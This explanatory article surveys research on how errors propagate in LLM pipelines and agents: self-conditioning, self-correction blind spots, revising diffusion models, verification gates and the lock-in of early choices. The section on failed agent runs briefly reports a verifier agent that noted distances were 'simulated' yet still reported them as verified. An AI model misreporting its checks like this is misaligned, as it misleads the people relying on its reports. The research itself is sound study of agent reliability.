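Removing a model's own earlier replies from a conversation can help or hurt, depending on the task. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, compares three versions of a conversation: one with the model's own earlier replies, one with replies by GPT-5.5 and one with only the user's messages. On the part where models tend to lose track of a changing state, 17 models averaged 61.3 points with their own replies, 75.4 with GPT-5.5's and 75.1 with no replies. On another part, which relies on memory for less prominent details, removing the models' own replies lowered the average from 44.3 to 41.2. Several of the models were thinking models, so thinking does not seem to protect a model from its own history in every task.

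Instructions were less effective. Asking non-thinking models to write out their reasoning in each turn did not remove self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues also told models to check the previous total before each new step and recalculate it if necessary. This made the Gemma3 models more accurate at first, but the checks filled their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

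Voting among several answers helped only slightly in the running-sum task. It worked far better in the Towers of Hanoi experiment described earlier, where each call received the current position but no long history. The difference may be because the running-sum answers were all generated from a context with the same mistakes.

### Newer models and realistic tasks

Thinking also greatly increases how much a model can do in one turn. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Grok 4 could add 384, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432 and GPT-5 could add the 2,176 mentioned earlier. These results date from 2025, and later models have mostly been tested in other ways.

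*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides long command-line tasks into six segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed each segment in an average of 88 percent of the runs that reached it, and GLM-5.3-Flash in 74 percent. As a result, 47 percent of Claude Sonnet 5.5's runs and 16 percent of GLM-5.3-Flash's passed all six. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D simulations in which each event must trigger the next. GPT-6 Astra scored about one-fifth as high on 13-step chains as on short ones, but its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, a tool for coding agents. Newer models therefore still do worse on longer tasks, but neither test shows how much of the decline comes from their own earlier mistakes, because neither altered the history of earlier steps that the models worked from.

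Avoiding errors and recovering from them also seem to be partly separate abilities. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) had ten models extend a Python program step by step, with one chance to repair it after each failed test. GPT-5 got furthest and recovered most often, but some smaller models recovered well without getting very far.

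Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a running sum is an artificial task. It has one correct plan, whereas an agent with many possible actions can succeed by a different route. The measure used for a whole run also doesn't count later repairs of a mistake. For more realistic evidence, the researchers looked through records of failed agent runs for cases where the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They judged that about 20 percent of failures in GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, along with 33 percent in a simulated web shop and 48 percent in a simulated household. These judgements are subjective, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do. The altered chat histories are much better evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes, though in a simpler setting.

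### Correcting one's own text and someone else's

A model may fail to correct an error partly because the error is in its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either at the start of the model's answer, for the model to continue, or in the user's message, for the model to reply to. Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

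A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own text instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time when the user makes the error, but 28 percent when the error is in its own text, has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average across 14 open models without thinking was 64.5 percent. Thinking models had a small or even negative blind spot.

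Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89 percent. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 12 percent of cases. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87 percent, slightly higher than for its thinking version. The models could correct the errors but rarely started to on their own. Tsui traces this to their training examples, which seldom show a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. Training a small Llama model further on 5,306 reasoning examples with such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 percent.

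The effect is probably smaller in normal use. The errors in the main test were planted, and placing one in the user's message also gives the model a new turn to respond. Tsui then took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise many of the rest.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and, in every case, told the model to audit it. In some versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. With the best of these labels, the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Part of the gain came from setting the claim apart, since brackets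 or tags without any role also helped. The final answers did not become more accurate, because models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. In a pipeline, however, an error that a model works around without mentioning it may remain in the notes for the next stage to use.

Models do not seem to resist correcting their own text when shown a repair. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, collected 85 drafts that broke a simple rule, such as a ban on commas, each with an edit that a program confirmed as a fix. The models that had written the drafts rejected 15 percent of these edits, and other models rejected 20 percent. The difference could be due to chance, and the sample is too small to rule out a modest bias in either direction. The study also covers only mid-tier models and simple rules.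 Still, together with the results of Tsui and of Chen and colleagues, it suggests that the main difficulty is noticing an error, not accepting a repair.

A model's training also affects what prompts it to notice a mistake. In an example from *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), a non-thinking model calculated x = 6, although the problem required x to be more than 7, and then went back to look for its mistake. In the paper's examples, non-thinking models correct themselves only after a visible failure like this, while thinking models sometimes doubt a step before anything has gone wrong. When a model does revise, it may not repair the specific fault. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes self-revision as writing a new answer that depends on the old one.

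A handoff might therefore help with some errors, because the next stage receives the text as input rather than as its own output. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems could partly avoid the blind spot this way. Receiving the text as input can help a stage detect that 13 × 745 is not 9,677, but it adds no evidence for checking a founding year.

### Models that can change earlier tokens

Some models can delete or replace a token after writing it. In an ordinary left-to-right model, deleting from the end takes the least computation, as *SequenceMatch* (2023) explains. The model stores its internal results for each token, and these depend on all the tokens before it. Removing the last three tokens leaves the remaining results valid, but changing a token in the middle means recomputing everything that follows. *SequenceMatch* therefore adds a backspace to the model's possible actions.

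*Reviser* (2026) trains models to write with a movable cursor and a delete action. The models used deletion almost entirely as a backspace, with all but 15 of 68,526 deletions removing the token they had just written. The researchers then inserted a single token, as if the model had just written it, and measured the probability that the model would delete it next.

| Planted token | Probability of deletion |
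|---|---|
| A repeat of the token before it | 0.85–0.87 |
| A token from the nearby text | 0.51–0.53 |
| A random token | 0.14–0.19 |
| A plausible but wrong token | 0.05 |
| The correct token | 0.04 |

The models had learned to remove visible glitches, but they deleted plausible errors, such as "78" in place of "87", hardly more often than correct text.

Diffusion language models can revise more freely because they do not write from left to right. A masked diffusion model, the usual type, works as follows:

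1. It starts with a row of blanks, which researchers call masks.
2. It predicts a token for every blank at once, using the visible tokens on both sides.
3. It keeps some of these predictions and leaves the other positions blank.
4. It repeats the last two steps until no blanks remain.

Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* that standard masked diffusion also fixes tokens permanently. If a sentence can begin "They sell" or "She sells", a model that fills both positions at once may produce "She sell", and it can't change either word afterward.

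The ReMDM method lets visible tokens become blank again. Suppose a text has 100 positions, 50 of them filled, and the schedule requires 51 after the next step. The standard method fills one blank on average. If ReMDM blanks each visible token with a probability of 2 percent, it removes one token on average and fills two blanks, which also gives 51. Because the expected number of blanks at each step is the same as in the standard method, ReMDM can use an existing model without retraining. At a constant 2 percent, a token has an 87 percent chance of becoming blank at least once in 100 steps. Many of these tokens will be correct, but by then the model has more surrounding text to predict from and will probably choose a suitable token again.

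One version of ReMDM is more likely to blank tokens that the model chose with low confidence. Another fills many of the positions in the ordinary way, repeatedly blanks and refills some of them, and then fills the rest. With more steps, the method produced better text than earlier diffusion models and nearly matched a left-to-right model of the same design. However, Zhai and colleagues, cited in *Test-Time Scaling for Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Aware Remasking* (2026), argue that confidence alone is a poor sign of correctness. A wrong year that the model wrote with high confidence would be among the last tokens blanked.

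LLaDA2.1, a large diffusion model from 2026, directly replaces a token it has already written if its best candidate for that position is different and probable enough. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes how such a model can fill blanks and edit earlier tokens in the same pass. The main benefit so far is speed, because the model can write a rough draft quickly and then repair it. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) calls the system experimental and reports that stuttering repetitions can remain when the draft is too rough.

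*Targeted Remasking* (2026) argues that blanking a suspect token is better than replacing it. A wrong replacement stays in the context and influences the predictions around it, whereas blanking removes the suspect token until the model has better evidence. This is similar to removing old turns from a chat. In tests on 12 benchmarks, blanking generally helped on tasks that need exact output, and the largest gain was 5.92% on a set of Chinese mathematics problems. The most common failure on those problems was correct reasoning followed by a garbled final answer, and blanking repaired 59.4% of those cases.

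These models have a new form of exposure bias. LLaDA2.1 learns to edit from texts in which random tokens replace some of the right ones, but in use it has to edit its own errors, which are more systematic. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes training on the model's own errors instead. The *Insertion-Deletion Transformer* (2020) had already used a similar idea. It has one network that inserts tokens and another that learns from the first one's mistakes to delete wrong tokens. To make sure there were mistakes to learn from, training randomly removed the right tokens from the first network's options some of the time, so that it inserted its most confident wrong choice.

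This revision happens within a single model call. A diffusion model could change 1978 to 1987 while writing the research notes, if something in its context favoured the right year. Once the notes pass to the outline stage, a diffusion model there could revise only its own sentences. To change the notes, the program would have to call the research stage again, which works equally well with a model that writes from left to right.

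## What happens to an error at each handoff

As with the wrong founding date, later stages build new statements on a wrong number, so the error changes form from one stage to the next. Singh and Pawar measured how well a checker can find such an error at each point in the financial pipeline described earlier, in which an analyst, a writer and a reviewer each see only the text from the stage before.

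### From a figure to an approved report

In their example, the researcher's notes list $71.2 billion as Boeing's cost of goods sold (what the company spends to make the products it sells). The true figure is $63.1 billion.

| Stage | What it adds | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Costs were $71.2 billion | One line of the company's filing |
| Analyst | Costs rose 8.3 percent | The correct figures for both years |
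| Writer | The rise reflects supply chain disruptions | Both figures, and evidence about the cause |
| Reviewer | Approval of the analysis as sound | All of the above, none of which it receives |

Each change of form makes checking harder. Anyone with the filing can check the first figure by finding one line. Many pairs of figures give a growth rate of 8.3 percent, so the rate alone doesn't show which figure is wrong. The writer then names supply chain disruptions as the cause, which sounds believable whether or not costs rose.

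The error also becomes harder to repair. A rise of 8.3 percent to $71.2 billion implies costs of $65.7 billion the year before. The true figure, $63.1 billion, is 4 percent lower than that, so the report explains an increase that never happened. Correcting only the total would leave the wrong growth rate and the explanation in place.

### How detection falls

Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on 140 questions from FinanceBench, which are based on real company filings and have known numerical answers. GPT-4o mini carried out all four stages. After the research stage, a program planted two or three errors per question, 346 in all. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 percent and moved percentages by 3 to 12 points.

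Two checkers then examined the output of every stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without any sources. A simple program compared the numbers with the reference answers, the supporting passages and the researcher's original notes.

| Output checked | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the program | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
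| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of GPT-4o's decline occurred between the researcher's notes and the analyst's text, when the analyst turned figures into ratios and growth rates. The reviewer only edited the text and made little difference. This suggests that changing the form of the information matters more than the number of stages.

Stronger models helped, but even the best of the five tested, Qwen3.5-397B, found only 87.0 percent of the errors in the researcher's notes. The models caught false percentages more easily than false dollar amounts, because a cost figure that is 12.8 percent too high, as in the Boeing example, is still believable for a company of that size.

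Singh and Pawar conclude that 23.7 percent of the errors survived undetected in the final report and that the pipeline had made them invisible. Some of these errors may instead have been deleted, since a checker can also miss an error when the false number is no longer in the text. In a separate experiment with another model, about 39 percent of the planted numbers disappeared from the final report with no checks in place. Even then, a growth rate based on a deleted figure could remain.

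### Gates compared with an end check

That separate experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four stages and compared three arrangements. The first had no checks, the second had a numerical check after the reviewer, and the third used the same kind of check as a gate at each of the three handoffs. When a gate found a false value, it added a note with the correction for the next stage.

| Result | No check | End check | Gates at every handoff |
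|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors replaced by the correct value | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates clearly worked. The end check could not have improved the reports, because no stage ran after it to make corrections. Its small effect therefore doesn't support Singh and Pawar's argument that the timing of checks matters more than whether a pipeline has them. The first two arrangements produced their reports in the same way, and the 2.3-point difference between them is presumably chance.

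The gates therefore had two advantages over the end check. They acted earlier, and their findings could change the report. A fair test of timing would let the end check correct the report or send it back. Some pipelines can repair errors at the end, such as those that write code, where a failed test shows that something needs fixing. In a financial report, a late repair would mean finding every growth rate and explanation that depends on the false number, so early correction probably still has some advantage, but this experiment can't show how much.

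It is also uncertain whether the gates lowered report quality. Reports from the gated pipeline scored 0.51 points lower than those from the pipeline with an end check, but only 0.23 lower than those from the pipeline with no check. The two pipelines without gates differed by 0.28, though they should have produced equally good reports. Some loss is plausible, because for 87 of the 266 errors that the gates caught, a later stage removed the false value without adding the correct one. The rating covered only internal consistency, so a coherent report built on a false figure could score well.

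Few real pipelines could copy these gates exactly, because the gates had reference answers. With those answers, they challenged a correct value in only one of 266 interventions. An ordinary gate could check copied figures by comparing the researcher's notes with the filing, if it found the right line. GPT-4o's 72.0 percent is closer to what a gate could do without any source. However, Singh and Pawar do not report how often GPT-4o flagged correct figures, and many false alarms would also do harm.

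### Where to put the gates

The first gate caught 75.4 percent of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9 percent. Singh and Pawar therefore advise designers to invest in the first handoff, and they consider the last gate hard to justify when resources are limited. Checking early also makes sense because real errors pass through later steps before anyone notices them. In the failed agent runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined, a median of five recorded hops lay between an error's origin and its first symptom.

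But the experiment planted every error before the first gate, so the later gates could catch only what the first had missed. In real use, errors can also enter after the first gate, as when the analyst miscalculates a growth rate or the writer invents a cause. A designer would do better to put a gate after each stage that adds facts and have it check the new facts.

Flagging an error does not always remove it. After the first gate, 70.2 percent of the planted numbers still appeared in the analyst's text, compared with 92.2 percent in the pipeline without checks. The larger drop came after the second gate, to 24.6 percent in the writer's text, compared with 65.9 percent without checks. The second gate flagged 51.7 percent of all the errors. The first gate had already flagged nearly all of these, and the repeated warning may have helped the writer act on them. Singh and Pawar did not test the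 first gate alone, so its contribution is unknown.

They do offer a formula for predicting how many errors survive. It multiplies the shares that each gate misses:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

The product of the gates' miss rates predicts that 10.6 percent of errors escape. The measured survival rate was 16.2 percent, and Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to numbers that changed format, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B". But the survival rate excludes errors that passed the gates and then dropped out of the text for other reasons. The product should instead match the share of errors that passed every gate, which was 23.1 percent.

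The first gate missed 85 of the 346 errors. If the later gates had caught these as often as they caught errors in general, they would have caught 48 and missed 37. Instead, they caught about 5 and missed 80.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) explains mathematically how errors get through a series of gates. If a gate lets a particular error through with probability α, the error gets through k similar gates with probability αᵏ. The share of all errors that get through is the average of αᵏ. If α differs from error to error, this average is higher than the average α raised to the power k.

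Suppose a gate misses 30 percent of errors on average. If gates miss errors independently, so that every error has a 30 percent chance of passing each gate, only 0.24 percent get past five gates. If instead 30 percent of errors always pass and the rest never do, 30 percent get past any number of gates. Han works through a case between these extremes. Half of the answers are wrong at the start, and after five gates 4.7 percent of the accepted answers are still wrong, about 20 times as many as independent gates would leave.

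Later gates perform worse because they mostly receive errors that earlier gates have missed, so adding more gates of the same kind brings little benefit. It can even make the accepted answers less reliable if the gates reject sound answers faster than they remove the remaining errors. Han recommends gates that differ in their evidence, method or model family. The results come from theory and simulated data, but they fit what happened in the financial pipeline, where all three gates used the same program to match numbers. A number in a format that the program couldn't read might pass all three.

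### What a handoff should carry

A gate needs something to check against, and ordinary prose often omits it. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) notes that the reader of a free-form summary can't tell which statements are confirmed by records, which rest on memory and which are in dispute.

Adding a reviewer doesn't always stop an error from spreading. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the first agent in six common multi-agent frameworks an outdated notice about a data source. In five of them, including some with a reviewer or tester, every agent eventually adopted the false information. Xie and colleagues propose keeping a shared record of each claim's source, its links to other claims, and whether anything has confirmed it. An unverified claim can still move to later stages, but it carries a tag, and those stages do not treat it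 as established.

The original evidence is the most useful thing to keep. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) describes a system that compares each stage's output with the evidence the first stage retrieved, as well as the text the current stage received. Because the top page might be false, the system also compares the output with a summary of the top three pages.

In a test on questions that require facts from several pages, checking against the evidence alone detected 61.2 percent of planted errors. The full system, which also tracks changes in meaning and confidence between stages, detected 92.5 percent. Across four sets of questions, it reduced wrong final answers by 82.1 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for a check on the final answer. But Mishra's system could also search again or return to an earlier stage, while the paper describes the final check only as evaluating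 the answer. The difference may therefore reflect the ability to repair errors as well as the timing of the checks, as in Singh and Pawar's comparison. Mishra also reports 500 error-free test runs, but the listed parts add up to 600, so the reported false alarm rate of 5.3 percent is somewhat uncertain.

A list of sources is not enough to support a claim if several of them repeat the same guess. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) uses 100 sets of web pages written about invented subjects. Each set seems to offer several sources for a claim, but all of them rely on one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the problem in 97 of the 100 sets. But the next call presented the claim as established in 76 cases when it received only GPT-4o's written summary. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict as a separate label reduced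 this to 3 cases.

GPT-4o presented the claim as established in 72 cases even with all the pages in its context, so the missing pages were not the main cause. It could judge the sources when asked, but did not do so when writing an ordinary answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made no such mistakes with the pages in their context, so part of the problem comes from the model rather than the handoff.

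The four OpenAI models that received labels from Claude Opus presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. The labels worked equally well as a fixed English sentence or a JSON field. A freely written explanation of the evidence was less reliable, because its extra qualifications led the models to reject 40 of the well-supported claims.

The models also followed wrong labels. When a weaker model mislabelled a weak claim as independently supported, the models that received the label presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 cases. A label therefore makes every later stage depend on the accuracy of the stage that assigned it. Jiao and colleagues tested only one claim per handoff, so it is unclear how well labels work in a long report with hundreds of claims.

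A handoff can also hide how uncertain the earlier stage was. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must choose one of three search queries. It might give the first a probability of 95 percent, or only 36 percent, with the others at 34 and 30 percent. In both cases it passes on the same query, and the next stage can't tell the difference. A confidence score would distinguish the two cases but wouldn't show what the agent was unsure about. A researcher who is unsure which year a figure belongs to should say so, because the next stage can then check the year.

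Shi and colleagues propose passing on some of the model's internal values as well. In a small test with Qwen-1.5B, these values were better than a score or a written description at predicting which answers were uncertain. The test did not measure whether passing them on made final answers more accurate, and users of many commercial models cannot access such values.

A handoff can weaken a condition or assumption without removing it from the text. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a requirement could reach the next agent as only a caveat. Restoring the requirement's full structured description raised recognition from 6.2 to 99.2 percent.

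For the Boeing figure, a handoff that carried all of this might contain the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | $63.1 billion |
| Meaning | Cost of goods sold, with the financial year |
| Source | The filing, with the page and the exact line |
| Status | Confirmed against the filing |
| Doubts | None, or a note that the company later restated the figure |
| Used in | The growth rate and the paragraph on costs |

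The last field would show a later stage what else to change if the value turned out to be wrong. A complete record can still be false. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks between agents, points out that correctly formatted data can still break a rule about prices or payouts.

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VERIMAP, a system that combines structured handoffs with specific checks. A planning model divides the task, gives every input and output a name and a format, and writes checks for each part, either as short programs or as instructions for a model. The comparison system uses a general verifier, which judges each result against the instructions for that part. With replanning turned off in both, VERIMAP solved 32.0 percent of a set of olympiad mathematics problems, and the other system solved 23.6 percent. On hard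 programming tasks, the figures were 31.1 and 28.4 percent. GPT-4.1 did the planning and GPT-4o mini carried out the parts, so newer models would probably score higher with either system.

The checks often made mistakes. With replanning turned on, the general verifier passed every wrong solution to the programming tasks. VERIMAP's checks passed only about two in five of its wrong solutions, but rejected about half of its correct ones. On the olympiad problems, they passed more than nine in ten wrong answers. Specific checks helped most where a program could test the result.

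One of the olympiad problems shows how much a check can depend on what the handoff includes. It asks whether there is a value of x that never solves this equation, whatever the value of a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

The model rearranged the equation to express a as a fraction. The denominator is zero when x is 2 or −2, so the model gave both as answers. But when x is −2, the numerator is also zero and the original equation holds for every a, so only 2 is correct. The general verifier received the result of the second step without the earlier work, and it accepted −2. VERIMAP's plan also passed on the output of the first step, which allowed its check to catch the error. The model found the right answer on its next attempt.

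## How early choices become locked in

An early choice is locked in when it is wrong but continues to affect later work because the system cannot or does not revise it. Not every early error gets locked in, since a later stage may drop a wrong figure or work out the right one. Lock-in has four causes, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

### Four causes

The simplest cause is that later stages cannot send work back to earlier ones. In the history of the bicycle-parts firm, the edit stage may be able to correct the founding year from 1978 to 1987, but it cannot rerun the outline stage that planned around the false date. An instruction that lets the edit stage return the draft to an earlier stage would remove this cause.

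Early choices can also become locked in when a later step lacks the evidence to correct them, as when the editor never receives the firm's web page. The remedy in this case is to include the source in the handoff.

An agent can also have the evidence and not act on it. Suppose the designer adds the web page to the edit stage's context. The year is 1987 on the page and 1978 in the draft, but the model is instructed to make the prose smoother, so it polishes the sentence and leaves the year alone. A separate check that compares each date with the page might help, but a return path or more documents would not.

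Finally, revision may cost more than it seems to be worth. An editor that notices the wrong year can change one number, or it can have the research, outline and draft stages run again. Rerunning them takes three more calls and may introduce errors into sections that were sound. The cost also rises as the work goes on. The outline stage could have fixed the date by changing one line, but the editor also has to find the interval of twelve years and the section on the recession. (How large the benefit must be before replanning pays is a separate calculation.)

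Fixing one of these causes may have no visible effect while another remains. For example, if a designer adds a return path to a pipeline whose editor lacks the evidence, the reports will not improve, and the designer may wrongly conclude that return paths are useless.

### Evidence that agents had and did not use

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines whether agents in failed runs had evidence against their mistakes, and what they did with it. It covers 95 failures of six multi-agent systems, 88 of them from Who&When, a public collection in which teams of agents answer research questions. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form, recording the earliest fault that led to the failure, any evidence against it that appeared before the failure, and what the agents did about that evidence.

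In the Who&When runs, the typical fault occurred 18 percent of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), information already in the record or added later contradicted the fault.

| Contrary evidence before the failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Present, but no agent received it | 1 |
| In an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
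| An agent acted on it | 7 |

In one run, for example, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms at those distances as verified.

Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning. Four of the responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it. A typical replan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the previous one, so the agent soon entered a similar loop.

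These figures cannot show how often agents recover, because they come only from failed runs. Suppose agents meet contrary evidence in 1,000 runs, correct the error in 900 and fail in the other 100. A collection of failures would contain only those 100, and the agents would seem hardly ever to use evidence. The result for the 34 responses is even less surprising, because the form records a fault only if its consequences reached the failure, which excludes any fault the agents fully repaired. The agents did repair some errors in these runs. In 11 of the Who&When runs, human labellers had marked an earlier step as the decisive mistake, and in most of these the agents had corrected that mistake before failing because of another.

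The researchers also did not choose the 95 runs at random. They used 20 pilot runs, chosen to cover a range of lengths, and the first batches that Claude completed, which they had balanced by length. They dropped seven very long records, and no human repeated the coding. As a partial check, they compared the step Claude identified as faulty with the human labels, and the two were within one step of each other in 52 of the 88 Who&When runs. Some of the agents also had no chance to recover. In about half of the 29 runs by Magentic-One, one of the six systems, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued an answer that no agent had written.

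The study is more informative about why failed runs became locked in. In 60 of the 95 runs, agents had contrary evidence but did not act on it, and many of the systems could retry or replan. The main problem was therefore neither missing evidence nor the lack of a way back. The researchers judged that restoring an agent's own state to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, which a restored agent would have followed again. They thought an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have reached the fault in 70 runs. They did not rerun the tasks to test these judgements.

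In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on increasingly long tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They collected more than 3,100 runs. Success fell sharply once a task combined more than a few subtasks. A model sorted the failures into seven categories, which could overlap. On 40 runs, agreement between its labels and a human's was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

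One category, history error accumulation, covers mistakes that later steps build on. In a database example, an agent creates a table but forgets to leave out deleted records, and all its later analyses reuse the table and give inflated totals. In another, a command fails without an error message, and the agent issues further commands that depend on it. Wang and colleagues argue that early mistakes in dividing up a task are especially harmful because undoing them later takes a lot of work. In the database example, correcting the table means redoing every analysis based on it. Their claim about early mistakes is an interpretation of the failures, not a measurement of how much work going back would have taken.

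### Answering before the request is complete

An experiment that includes successes as well as failures can measure how much an early choice harms the result. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split each of 600 complete requests for code, database queries, calculations and other work into pieces. GPT-4o mini, playing the user, then revealed at most one piece per message.

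In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model given the 20 and the 60 but not the melting rate may answer "three hours", and it has to abandon that answer once the melting rate is provided.

All 15 models did worse when the request arrived in pieces over several messages, by an average of 39 percent. The models kept 95 percent of their original performance when they received the same pieces as a list in one message, so rewording was not the main reason for the drop. The scoring favoured the conversations, since a model got credit for its best answer at any point.

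Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of scores) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). The score in the good runs fell by only about 16 percent, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but they seldom recovered after making a mistake in a conversation. The researchers found that models offered complete answers too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on their own earlier attempts.

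They also tried repeating the user's information, on four of the six tasks:

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, then all the pieces in a final message | 76.6 | 66.5 |

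The last row is the clearest evidence of lock-in. The final message contained everything the model needed and, according to the 2026 conference version of the paper, also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list without the conversation. Since the model had the information and was allowed to give a new answer, the earlier exchange itself must have lowered its score.

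A stage in a fixed pipeline usually avoids this problem because it starts with a fresh context and receives its whole input at once. The problem is more likely in an agent loop or a revision loop, where the model's earlier attempts stay in its context. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one with a single message containing all their requirements, which amounts to giving the task to a new stage.

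The two thinking models in the experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others, although thinking had removed self-conditioning in the running-sum task. A running sum only requires a model to ignore its old answers and recalculate, while these conversations also require it to detect when it still lacks the information to answer. The thinking models' replies were 33 percent longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. *Hy-MultiTurn* found a similar limit in newer models. Turning thinking on raised the scores of all five model families that allowed it by 7 to 14 points, but it helped least in tests of whether a model could hold back an action.

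When Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, the average loss fell from 39 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found a smaller loss when models could search for documents. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on 750 questions that require facts from several passages. When the models received a question in pieces, their answers were 11.7 percent worse on average, and the gap between good and bad runs grew by 47 percent. Gemma-4-31B's answers were almost as good on average as when it received the whole question at once.

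But much of this loss was unrelated to early commitment. Scores ran from 0 to 100, based on how closely an answer's words matched the reference answer. Rewording the question into a list of clues lowered scores by an average of 5.8 points across the seven search methods, mainly because some methods then found worse passages. Spreading the clues over several messages raised scores by 0.6 points, since the system searched again after each message. The system also had separate difficulty using the evidence, as answers in the conversation scored 11.6 points lower even when it found every necessary passage in both versions.

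Researchers disagree about what causes the loss. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to models misunderstanding what the user means, rather than to a lack of ability. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) identifies a related problem, in which models treat something the user has withdrawn as if it still applied. Models may make the same mistake with a corrected founding date if the old one remains in the context.

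Training can remove most of the loss, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to a request that arrives in pieces as they would to the complete request. The models then reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) rewards models for holding back an answer as well as for answering correctly. These results suggest that premature answers come largely from how models are trained and are not an inevitable result of writing from left to right.

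### Measuring when an agent settles

A designer might want to detect an early commitment before it does harm. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of it in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce while it processes text. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer each of 100 questions ten times, with tools to search for and retrieve documents. Random sampling made the runs differ. At the fourth step of each run, they recorded a list of 8,192 numbers from a middle layer. They compared the lists from two runs, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

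cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Its average over all pairs of runs (45 pairs for ten runs) measures how similar the model's internal states have become by that step. Mehta and Datta call this convergence representational commitment.

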